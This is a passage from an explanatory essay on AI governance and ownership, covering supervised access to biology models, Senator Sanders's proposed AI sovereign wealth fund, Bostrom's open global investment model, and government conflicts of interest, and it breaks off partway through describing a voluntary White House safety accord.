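If the laboratory only needs predictions, it could apply for API access. The model's operator might hold a video call with the lead researcher or check a government ID, then look for publications or other evidence that the researcher belongs to the scientific community. If the laboratory wants the full model, perhaps to retrain it on unpublished data, the operator would also check the details of the project. It could read the grant documents or call a colleague at the university who knows the plans. A laboratory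 using a narrower, level 3 model for gene therapy could get API access with little more than proof of its affiliation.

Toh and Jain would probably put the influenza model in Tier 3 because of its possible consequences. The laboratory could use the model under supervision but would be unlikely to get a copy it could run without anyone recording its use.

Under regulated source, a university would apply to join a group of approved organisations. It would have to show that it met the regulator's standards, which would presumably include strong security. Once admitted, it could learn how the developer built the model, check the method for errors and perhaps build a better model. It would also have to share its own improvements with the other members.

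That is much more than the laboratory needs to study influenza, and it might still not get a working model. If the sharing rule left out weights, the university would have to train its own version, which many universities could not afford. It would also have to protect other members' secrets in a workplace where students and visiting researchers come and go every year. A cautious regulator might therefore exclude most universities, leaving a group of large companies.

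Carter and Butchello report that most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to make their data and tools openly available. Under either design, a laboratory that retrained the influenza model could not publish the result in full without breaking its licence or the regulator's rules, so journals would have to accept restricted access for reviewers and other scientists.

A rejected applicant would have more recourse under regulated source. The university could point to the published standards and challenge the decision in court. Under Carter and Butchello's framework, the decision depends on the good-faith judgment of a developer or hosting platform, and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets the company suspend a customer's access at its sole discretion. But a public regulator could also offer a right of appeal to applicants for tiered access, without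 compulsory sharing.

Even a successful application might not get the laboratory started. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined public documents from ten programmes that give academics access to frontier AI. Nine had explicit eligibility criteria, but the public terms of eight or nine did not clearly let a researcher begin the intended use after receiving an award without further involvement from their institution. The count includes unclear cases and the sample is small. Still, a university's lawyers and security staff would probably take longer to approve membership of a sharing scheme than an API account, because membership would commit the university to giving away its own work.

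Newer and poorer universities would find it hardest to qualify. Carter and Butchello warn that checks of legitimacy tend to favour well-known, well-funded institutions over others, particularly those in the Global South, and one of their interviewees wanted a person to review applications instead of an automated system. A reviewer can judge an unfamiliar researcher's credentials, but cannot supply the secure computers and staff that a university would need to hold frontier code. Supervised API access is the more realistic option for a laboratory at such a university.

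## The case for public ownership of AI companies

A regulator can tell an AI company whom to serve, or even make it share its methods, without owning any of it. Supporters of public ownership object that this leaves the profits and the decisions about what to build in private hands. The most ambitious American proposal, a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would put half the shares of every large AI company into a public fund.

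Supporters tend to combine four arguments: that companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, that public money paid for the underlying research, that everyone should share the gains, and that decisions this important need democratic control. These arguments support different remedies, some of which don't involve owning a company.

### AI as a product of collective knowledge

*Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a newspaper article in which Sanders wrote that "tech oligarchs" had fed books, songs, computer code, conversations and other material into their models without permission or payment. He called this theft and wrote that it was time "for us to reclaim it".

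The political scientist Furendal (2024) makes the argument more carefully in *Collective ownership of AI*. He begins with people whose work a developer can identify. The digital artist Greg Rutkowski had posted fantasy pictures online with detailed descriptions, which made them unusually useful for training, and image generators began to imitate his style. A licensing scheme could pay people like him. Adobe has already bought short videos of people walking or opening doors to train a video generator. Under such a scheme, developers would pay more for their training materials but would still own their models.

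Licensing works less well for everyone else. One person's posts and clicks are worth almost nothing until a company combines them with millions of other people's. Furendal mentions companies that help people sell their own data, but most users earn only $5 to $15 a month. It is also unclear what people have agreed to. Programmers had answered one another's questions on the website Stack Overflow since 2008, and many accepted its terms of service before they had heard of training data. When the company sold AI developers access to the answers, it cited a clause that made the answers its property.

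Furendal therefore prefers to treat the data as a commons, which living people inherited from earlier generations and added to. On this view, AI companies resemble landowners who fenced off common land. Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that private landowners owed compensation to everyone they had shut out, and proposed a grant for each person at the age of 21, but he would have let the landowners keep the land. Furendal accepts that the argument for AI is limited in the same way. It shows that the companies should share their gains, which they could do through a tax that funds a grant or a basic income, but not that anyone else should own the companies.

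A sceptic might deny that AI companies owe anyone compensation for data, because copying a web page leaves it there for others. Furendal compares this objection to the case of a power company that builds a hydroelectric plant on a stream and owns the electricity while the water flows on. He replies that AI companies had a unique opportunity to collect data when people had written most of the web. Later developers will find it full of machine-written text, and training on it may make models worse. He adds that AI may ruin the news sites that pay people to write well. The first part of this reply looks weaker now that developers deliberately use the output of strong models to train others. The harm to news sites is still a good reason to compensate publishers.

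The argument also fails to justify limiting the fund to one country. Humanity's knowledge includes the work of Nigerian novelists and Korean programmers, but Sanders's fund would pay only people in the United States. If contributing to the data made people owners, part of the public's half would belong to people in other countries.

### Public money for the underlying research

The economist Mariana Mazzucato has argued that private research depends on basic science that governments fund. Academic institutions built most of the notable AI models until the mid-2010s. Taxpayers therefore paid for much of the early, risky work, and arguably should receive some of the return.

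This is a fair point about the past, but companies have paid for most of the expensive part. Furendal cites estimates that Google's original Transformer cost about $900 to train in 2017, while its Gemini Ultra cost around $190 million in 2023. That year companies released 108 foundation models (the large general models that other products run on), while academic institutions released 28. The argument would also apply to drug companies and phone makers, which rely on public research too. And it supports a return in proportion to what the public contributed, which nobody has shown was half the value of the AI industry.

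The case for public ownership is strongest when a government agrees on a price before it pays. The US government's 2025 stake in the chipmaker Intel came close to this, but the government changed the terms late. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, write that officials demanded about 10% of the company as they ended a grant from the previous administration. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the government invested $8.9 billion, and by October 2026 the shares were worth roughly $41 billion, down from as much as $61 billion. An ordinary grant would have given taxpayers none of that gain directly.

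### Sharing the gains

The third argument is that AI could reduce government revenue just as more people need support. If AI replaces many workers, income will move from wages to the owners of machines and companies. Welfare states rely heavily on income tax, which unemployed workers and machines don't pay.

Governments could respond by taxing capital, without owning shares in the companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on AI shortly before Sanders announced his bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

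A tax and a shareholding can bring in the same money. If a company earns $10 billion and pays it all out, a 20% tax on profits and a 20% stake are each worth $2 billion to the state. A profits tax raises nothing from a growing company that still makes a loss, though shares in it may gain value. Shares in the parent company also entitle the state to part of the profits from foreign subsidiaries, which a national tax may miss. But a tax applies to whichever companies succeed in future, while shares in today's leaders could become worthless if new competitors replace them.

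Furendal prefers ownership here mainly for a political reason. Many people resent redistribution because they feel the state is taking what belongs to them. If a public fund owned part of the companies, its payments would be dividends to legitimate owners. This seems plausible for a fund that built up its holdings slowly, perhaps by accepting part of each year's profits as shares. It is less plausible for a law that took half of every large AI company at once, since shareholders would see the transfer itself as expropriation. Gioino reports a related objection from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, which points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned.

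### Democratic control

One of two arguments about democracy that Furendal discusses is that a few unelected executives and engineers make decisions that affect everyone. He cites the political theorist Robert Dahl, who argued that if democracy is the right way to govern a state, it must also be the right way to govern a business. Voters can influence AI companies through legislation, but they mostly react to decisions the companies have already made.

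A strict licensing law could give the public a say in advance, without ownership, by requiring companies to get permission before training a powerful model. Ownership adds inside information and the power to propose alternatives. A director sees a company's plans early and can suggest a different product, whereas a regulator can usually only approve or forbid what the company puts forward. But a government could also require companies to give public representatives seats on their boards without taking any shares.

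The other argument is that AI companies may become rich enough to gain undue influence over democratic institutions. They might lobby for weak laws, or threaten to move jobs and investment elsewhere if a country raised its taxes. Redistribution would leave this power in place, and the companies might use it to undermine regulation. Furendal finds this the most convincing argument for collective ownership, and it is the only one that gives ownership a clear advantage over both taxes and regulation.

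But a company strong enough to defeat a regulation could probably also defeat a bill to take its shares. Lawmakers can therefore take shares only while the companies are still weak enough to regulate, when it is hardest to show that public ownership is needed. Sanders already faces a version of this problem. In June, he complained that AI companies' ability to spend money against their opponents in elections made it harder to negotiate with them, Roll Call reports.

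The argument also depends on the state being accountable to its voters. Furendal warns that a small political elite could otherwise abuse collective ownership. Opponents of state ownership take this concern much further, because the state would add economic power to its political power.

### From a public laboratory to nationalization

These arguments don't all call for the same kind of public ownership.

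| Form | What the public owns | What the public gains | What private owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public laboratory | Its own models | A public service and the knowledge of how to build it | Their companies |
| Minority stake | Some of a company's shares | Part of the dividends and of any rise in value | Control, unless the shares carry special rights |
| Half or more | At least half the shares | Most or half of the dividends, with a veto or full control | The remaining shares |
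| Full nationalization | The whole company | All the profits, losses and decisions | Any compensation the state pays |

In 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed a public laboratory in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, published on Schneier on Security. They wanted the US government to fund and direct its own AI programme, with technical experts in federal agencies, and to make the models widely available so that small businesses and non-profits could build on them. The government would not need to own chip factories or data centres. They rejected a cheaper plan, in which the government would buy or license private models, because it would give the public little insight into how companies trained them.

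They acknowledged that public models might be worse and arrive later, but thought wider access was worth it. They estimated that one competitive training run would cost more than $100 million. If better algorithms cut the cost of a fixed capability threefold each year, which is the slower estimated rate, matching a $100 million model from 2023 would cost about $4 million by 2026. A government could easily afford that. But the leading companies would have built much better models by then, so a public laboratory would have to choose between building cheap models that lag behind and spending very large sums to keep up.

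Gioino compares AI with electricity, where there is a precedent for public ownership. In the 1930s only about 10% of rural Americans had electricity, largely because private companies found them unprofitable to serve. The government stepped in through a public body, the Tennessee Valley Authority. The case for a public laboratory is different, because private companies already offer AI to almost anyone with an internet connection, often free. People would use the public version because they trusted it more or wanted to inspect it. A public laboratory also would not stop a private company from building a system that voters considered dangerous.

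A minority stake has the opposite strengths. It brings in money from private companies, but a 5% shareholder can rarely change what they do. Some companies have given their founders extra votes, so even a much larger shareholder may have little influence. A government can get around this with a "golden share", which lets it veto specified decisions. The US government used one in its 2025 deal with U.S. Steel.

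Full nationalization would give the state the most control, but the state would also have to pay the companies' costs. Furendal calls it a much more radical method than buying shares, and notes that it would still leave most of the world's population without influence. He also considers worker cooperatives, which would help the employees of AI companies but not the workers AI had replaced.

### How the Sanders bill would work

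Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 18 June as S. 4825. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds shares or other assets for the public. This one would get its shares through a one-time 50% tax that companies would pay in stock.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, each company would issue new shares to the fund until the fund held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but their percentage stake in the company would halve. The government would pay nothing for its shares, and the company would not need to provide any cash.

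The company would have to issue each class of share in proportion, including any with extra votes, so founders who control their companies through special shares would lose that control. Suppose a company has 80 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder owns 20 million special shares with ten votes each. After the tax, the founder's share of the votes would fall from 71% to about 36%, and the fund would have 50%.

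The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. This includes developers of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations (about 30 times as many as GPT-3 needed), data-centre owners, and makers of AI chips or advanced robots. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work within 90 days, so Google could not run its search engine and its AI laboratory as one company. A company with AI receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares, so some companies would probably stop growing or split up to stay below the threshold.

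"One-time" is also slightly misleading, since the company would owe the fund a matching share for each new one it issued later, including shares for employees. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company raises $10 billion by selling new shares. The new investors would get shares worth $10 billion, but the matching shares would raise the fund's holding from $50 billion to $55 billion and reduce the earlier private shareholders' from $50 billion to $45 billion. In effect, the earlier shareholders would give the fund $5 billion, half the amount raised. This would discourage laboratories from selling shares to pay for training, which is how many of them have covered their losses.

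### Who would vote the public's shares?

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists that congressional leaders drew up, and the Senate would confirm them. The members would include representatives of labour and public safety, and people with experience in AI, privacy and managing large funds. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

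Under the bill's text, the Senate majority leader would draw up four lists and the Speaker of the House three, and they would have to consult senior members of both parties for only five of the seven. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, nonetheless describes the lists as bipartisan. If one party held the presidency and both chambers, as the Republicans did in June 2026, its leaders would control every list and every nomination. The public would have a say through its elected representatives, but perhaps not the independent say Sanders wants.

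With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority. In practice it might have more power, because many shareholders don't vote. If the owners of a fifth of the other shares didn't vote, the commission would cast about 56% of the votes. It would also nominate as many directors as its shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if this reduced the company's profits.

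Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but another clause might prevent the commission from using this power to slow the whole industry. The clause would bar the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinated how they compete. Making OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all delay their next models would arguably break this rule. If the commission delayed only one company, the others could overtake it. Congress would probably need to write a safety exception before the commission could order a general slowdown.

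### Where the $1,000 would come from

The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus administrative costs. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. Five per cent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people, which matches the office's figure of "more than $1,000". Congress would have to approve the spending each year and could put some of it towards health care, education or housing instead of payments to individuals.

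The larger problem is where the fund would get $350 billion in cash. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. The bill's text is narrower, since it bars any payout that would require selling shares but does not clearly ban selling them for other reasons. The effect on the yearly payments is much the same.

A company pays the same dividend on every share of a given class, so if the fund owned half the shares and needed $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion, half of it to private shareholders. They could not pay anywhere near that much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, cites a projected loss of $14 billion for OpenAI in 2026. xAI lost $6.4 billion from its operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic was on course for its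 first profitable quarter, with annualised revenue approaching $47 billion. Even if Anthropic had paid shareholders a full year's revenue at that rate and spent nothing on staff or computing, the fund's half would have covered less than 7% of the $350 billion.

Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable. Most of the dividends would therefore have to come from chipmakers and data-centre owners, some of which are very profitable. Even they would struggle to pay out 5% of their market value a year. Large American companies typically pay 1% to 2%. At 1.5%, the fund would receive $105 billion, or around $310 a person.

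Selling shares would solve the cash problem, but the public would gradually lose control. If the fund sold 5% of its holding each year, a 50% stake would shrink to about 30% after ten years. The public could have the full payment from the start or a lasting veto, but probably not both until the companies earned far more.

Sanders uses Norway and Alaska as models, but their payouts are less generous or less reliable than his figure suggests. Norway limits yearly spending to 3% of its fund, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026). The same rate would give Americans about $620 each. Alaska's payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. An AI fund would probably fluctuate more, because all its money would be in one industry whose share prices depend on hopes of future profit. The bill might also lower those prices, since investors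 would pay less for a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit.

Sanders's office claims that if the companies lost value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. If the companies lost half their value, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion and the payment would fall to around $500.

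### OpenAI's fund and the White House talks

The bill presents AI companies as supporters of the idea. In April, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Anthropic also proposed national funds with stakes in AI, and Musk wanted the federal government to send people cheques. These proposals would mostly share the gains. Sanders told reporters he wanted to go further than Altman and give the public the power "to stand up and say no".

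Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials before Sanders announced his bill, Lichtenberg reports. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered talks about giving the government 5% of OpenAI. Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a government-run fund. If every company behind Sanders's $7 trillion estimate gave 5%, the fund would hold about $700 billion. A 5% payout from the fund would be worth around $100 a person, and the fund would face the same shortage of dividends. Altman's version would probably cover fewer companies and pay less. It would also leave the companies' present owners in control, which makes it much easier for them to accept.

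On 5 June, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and make the American public a partner. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, had warned that morning that nationalizing AI would speed up a fusion of corporations and government. Trump did not say how large the stakes would be, what the government would pay or whether ordinary people would receive any money.

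His administration has since bought stakes in many other companies. Cato counted roughly 20 in June and 41 by late November, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Mint's October count of 43 deals includes warrants, which the government may later exchange for shares. Mint puts the cost at around $30 billion and quotes an analyst who says that no chief investment officer oversees the portfolio. A Cato analyst told CBS News that the administration had bought the stakes without approval from Congress. Wilkins and Tucker, who support public shareholdings, complain that public debate has played little or no role. The deals may earn taxpayers a good return, as Intel has so far, but they do little to support the argument about democratic control if neither voters nor their representatives decide what the government buys or how it votes its shares.

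Late in November Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reported the remark but no decision or earlier talks. Trump had told CNBC that he would have "loved" to own part of Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. Mint still described the OpenAI stake as something Altman had discussed in July. Roll Call judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and unless it becomes law before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, he or another senator will have to reintroduce it.

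## The case for private ownership under public rules

Many opponents of Sanders's bill accept that AI needs public rules but don't want the state to own the companies it regulates. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations could address the same worries about jobs, safety and wealth. He objects to small government stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" as well as Sanders's proposed 50% stake, because each would involve officials in deciding how companies develop AI.

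### Objections to a state shareholder

Thierer's main concern is innovation. Nobody knows which technical approach will work, so in a competitive market many companies try different ones, and those that fail lose their investors' money. A government that part-owned the leading laboratories would have to choose which firms and methods to support. It would also lose money whenever a newcomer overtook one of those laboratories, which would give it a reason to protect today's leaders.

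Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) uses Facebook to illustrate the danger that regulating a company as a utility could make its dominance permanent. In 2019 Senator Warren proposed treating the largest technology platforms as utilities. But the share of American teenagers who used Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022, and a federal court found in 2025 that the government had not proved that its owner, Meta, had a monopoly. However, many teenagers moved to Instagram, which Meta also owns, and this weakens the example.

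Thierer's colleague Mark Dalton goes further in R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026), claiming that government ownership of important technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". He cites OECD research that found more political interference and worse performance where governments owned more of a company. "Reliably" is too strong, because Taiwan's government supplied almost half the starting capital of TSMC, which now makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If the harm grows with the size of the stake, the OECD research is also better evidence against Sanders's 50% than against the 5% that Altman discussed.

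The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), another free-market group, is more worried about political favours. CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* (2026) argues that public and private decisions become hard to tell apart once the government regulates, subsidises, buys from and owns the same companies. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, in *Government AI is a terrible idea*, treats OpenAI's reported offer of a stake as a warning sign. Large companies already have the lawyers and lobbyists to shape rules in their favour, and he expects them to exclude smaller competitors even more easily if the government shares their profits.

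Bloomberg also expects taxpayers to pay for bailouts when the companies become too big to fail. The American Conservative's *Copying China to Defend America?* similarly complains that Intel's managers may take less care if they think the government will always rescue them. But governments also rescue companies they don't own, as the United States did with its banks in 2008. A shareholding probably makes a rescue more likely, since officials would be embarrassed to lose the public's investment.

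David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears that a government AI could rewrite history, conduct mass surveillance and make public benefits conditional on approved behaviour (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). A passive 5% holding would add little to this danger. Governments can already buy AI for surveillance, and in June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models without owning any of the company. Sacks's argument is stronger against a fund with half the votes, because a future president and Senate could fill its board with loyalists.

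### Bostrom's open global investment model

These critics spend more time on the faults of state ownership than on how private companies should develop AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) offers a fuller alternative in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. One or more private companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares, and the host government would regulate the work. Bostrom thinks the present industry already roughly fits this model. He would like to move it closer to the model and resist proposals, such as nationalization, that would move it further away.

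Bostrom's most detailed example is a single American company, which he calls AGI Corp. It would list its shares on a stock exchange and sell them as widely as possible. Foreign governments, including strategic rivals of the United States, could buy them too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares would have more votes than others. His illustration has three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share, and he suggests reserving the shares with more votes for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

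He would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but share classes make it easy to spread only the profits. Suppose AGI Corp had 999 million one-vote shares and its founders held another million shares with 1,000 votes each. The founders would own 0.1% of the company and cast just over half the votes.

The next step is to make the company difficult to seize. Governments would promise not to nationalize it or impose punitive taxes, ideally in laws and treaties. AGI Corp could put some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad, so that no single government could take everything. Bostrom even suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys that the American data centres would need to keep running. If nine countries had keys and the centres needed signals from at least four, six countries would have to withhold their signals to shut the centres down. The US government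 seems unlikely to accept this for a technology it considered vital to national defence. Bostrom also relies on self-interest, since politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would lose money if a government confiscated the company.

AGI Corp would also need stronger governance than an ordinary large company. Its board might meet more often and have its own resources for checking on managers. The company could become a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives directors more freedom to put a stated mission ahead of profit. Bostrom would like charities and other non-profits to own a significant part of it.

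Finally, the government would set the rules. It could block unsafe products, vet staff to prevent espionage, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. Since AI may advance faster than lawmakers can write rules, Bostrom suggests that officials meet with the company regularly or work inside it. At the extreme, this could become a public-private partnership or a form of soft nationalization.

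Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several. A single company with a large lead could pause to test its safeguards without a competitor overtaking it. Several companies would compete on price, and none would have as much power over how AGI affects the world.

### Why not a Manhattan Project or a CERN?

Bostrom compares his model with two kinds of publicly run project. One is a national programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The other is an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

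| | Open global investment | Manhattan Project for AGI | CERN for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Shareholders in many countries | One government | Member governments |
| Main source of money | Investors | Taxpayers in one country | Taxpayers in member countries |
| Who can stop a decision | The company or the host government | The government | Members, under their agreed rules |
| Main weakness | Owners need money to take part | The rest of the world has no say | It may be slow to set up and hard to keep secure |

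Bostrom opposes a Manhattan Project for AGI partly because it would concentrate power. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the original Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. In Bostrom's model, a dangerous plan would need the support of both the company and the government, whereas a government that owned the project could proceed alone. Today's AI companies and their investors would also resist a national project more than one in which they kept their shares.

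A CERN for AGI would be fairer to other countries, and Bostrom acknowledges that some great powers might find it more acceptable than an American company. But governments could take years to negotiate it, and a multinational staff would make secrets harder to protect. It also would not stop competing projects. Intelsat, an international satellite consortium that began in the 1960s, did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own system, Intersputnik.

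Bostrom argues that his model would also be fairer than a national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so if they owned an AGI project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the global Gini coefficient for its ownership would be about 0.96. He estimates that worldwide share ownership is slightly less unequal, with a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92.

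This comparison depends on counting the whole world. Among Americans alone, an equally shared national project would have a coefficient of 0, while the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares, by Bostrom's figure. An American voter who cares about equality could reasonably prefer nationalization, and a Kenyan might gain little from either model. Bostrom replies that governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest, but someone would have to fund those purchases.

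### The windfall for early investors

One critic objected that the model would legitimise an enormous reward for the founders and early investors of AI companies. This critic had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion, out of concern that AI might cause human extinction. By the time Bostrom's proposal appeared, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. The critic thought it unfair for people they believed had made the world more dangerous to gain so much wealth and influence.

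Opening the company to new investors doesn't solve this problem. Stock market buyers pay a price that already reflects the profits investors expect. If AGI Corp first sold shares at a total value of $1 trillion, new investors would gain only if it did better than that price implied. Earlier owners would keep most of the rise up to $1 trillion.

Defenders of the model reply that society normally lets people keep what they earn under existing rules, and that changing the rules afterwards would set a bad precedent. Governments could still tax very large gains more heavily, perhaps with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, but a tax near 100% would amount to the confiscation that the model is meant to prevent. Lower rates would leave plenty of room for redistribution, but foreign governments might receive little of the revenue, because most of the founders would pay their taxes in the United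 States.

Bostrom's protection against confiscation has another drawback. Politicians who owned shares in AGI Corp would lose money if the state seized it, but they would also lose money if a safety regulator stopped it from releasing a profitable model. His plan could therefore create the conflict of interest that opponents of state ownership want to avoid, except that officials would hold the shares instead of the state. Requiring officials to sell their shares would reduce this conflict but would also weaken the protection.

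### Can a government regulate what it owns?

The United States has combined these roles before. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the nuclear programme from the army in 1947, and until 1964 only the government could legally own reactor fuel. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety.

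The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) separated its regulatory staff from its other staff in 1961, but the same five commissioners remained in charge of both. In the mid-1960s they decided not to publish a study that suggested a severe reactor accident could kill tens of thousands of people. In the early 1970s some of the AEC's own researchers testified that they doubted its assurances about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the agency in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while another agency took over research and development.

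The AEC's record is good evidence that promoting an industry can distort safety decisions. It is weaker evidence about ownership, because private utilities owned most of the power reactors that the AEC regulated. A government that badly wants its AI companies to beat China's has a similar conflict even if it owns no part of them. Splitting the AEC did not completely remove the problem either, since the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator.

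Chip exports are a more recent example. In April 2025 the US government banned sales of Nvidia's H20 processor to China on national-security grounds, according to Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism*. By August it had agreed to allow them if Nvidia and its competitor AMD paid it 15% of their Chinese revenue. In December it approved a processor about six times as powerful, this time for 25%. The administration may have had other reasons to change its mind, but even though it owned no shares in Nvidia, it would receive money only if it approved the sales.

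The government's Intel holding looks more passive. Persuasion reports that the government bought 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each and took no board seat. It also agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. But it received a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its foundry business, the factories that make chips for other companies. At the October 2026 share price, the government would pay less than $5 billion for shares worth about $20 billion, and other shareholders would bear most of the difference. The warrant therefore gives Intel a strong reason to keep control of the factories, whether or not the government votes its shares.

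Intel was already under political pressure before the deal, as Trump had publicly demanded about two weeks earlier that its chief executive resign. The stake may also grow beyond 9.9%. Mike Dolan, a columnist for Reuters, notes that Trump later said he "should have asked for more". Intel has so far been a poor test of the conflict of interest because its share price is high. The conflict would matter more if Intel were close to bankruptcy, or if an investigation threatened to wipe out the public's gain.

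U.S. Steel is a clearer case. The US government got its golden share when Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025. The share carries no right to profits, but the president can use it to block some plant closures and moves of production abroad. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use his veto, and U.S. Steel abandoned the plan.

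Granite City supports Dalton's claim that governments with golden shares intervene, since this government did so within about three months. It also supports Sanders's belief that a public veto can change what a company does. But the government was protecting a local plant, a popular cause with visible beneficiaries. Delaying a profitable AI model to prevent an uncertain disaster would be much harder, particularly if the government also shared the profits.

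### Would a ring-fenced fund avoid the conflict?

Some supporters of public stakes think better design can solve these problems. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that companies might offer a few per cent of their shares as political insurance, because this would cost them less than strict regulation or a forced break-up. He would put any public shares in a ring-fenced fund, separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial mandate.

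Kalash would also rule out special treatment for companies with public shareholders. They would face the same competition, safety and liability laws as everyone else and have to compete for government contracts, and the state would not promise to rescue them. These rules would remove much of the direct conflict, provided the fund and the regulators had separate leaders, which the AEC's two sides never did.

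The public would still have its own interest in high share prices. Suppose an AI fund paid every American $1,000 a year, and a strict safety law reduced the value of its shares by 20%. The payment would eventually fall to $800, and politicians who supported the law would have to explain why. Norway's oil fund largely avoids this problem because it invests only abroad, in companies that are regulated mostly by other governments, whereas an American AI fund would own companies that Congress regulates.

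A ring-fenced fund would also give up most of the control that Sanders wants. Without voting rights, it could share the profits but could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Even if it owned half the shares, the existing executives would still decide how much to spend on lobbying, so the fund would do little to curb the political influence that worries Furendal most.

Congress could give the fund votes on a few safety questions, but the people who managed the money would then have a conflict of interest when making safety decisions. Congress could avoid this by giving the veto to a separate safety agency with no financial interest in the companies, but that agency would be a regulator, and the fund would work much like a tax. Supporters of full public ownership might still prefer an owner with a conflict of interest to a regulator that the companies could defeat. For everyone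 else, Thierer's taxes and regulations would achieve most of what the fund could, with fewer opportunities for favouritism.

### The White House accord

Private ownership under public rules also requires someone to make and enforce the rules. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

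The accord is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and to prevent the models from hacking other systems. An internal team would check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check them again. An independent committee of the board would receive both sets of findings and make sure that the company fixed any problems.

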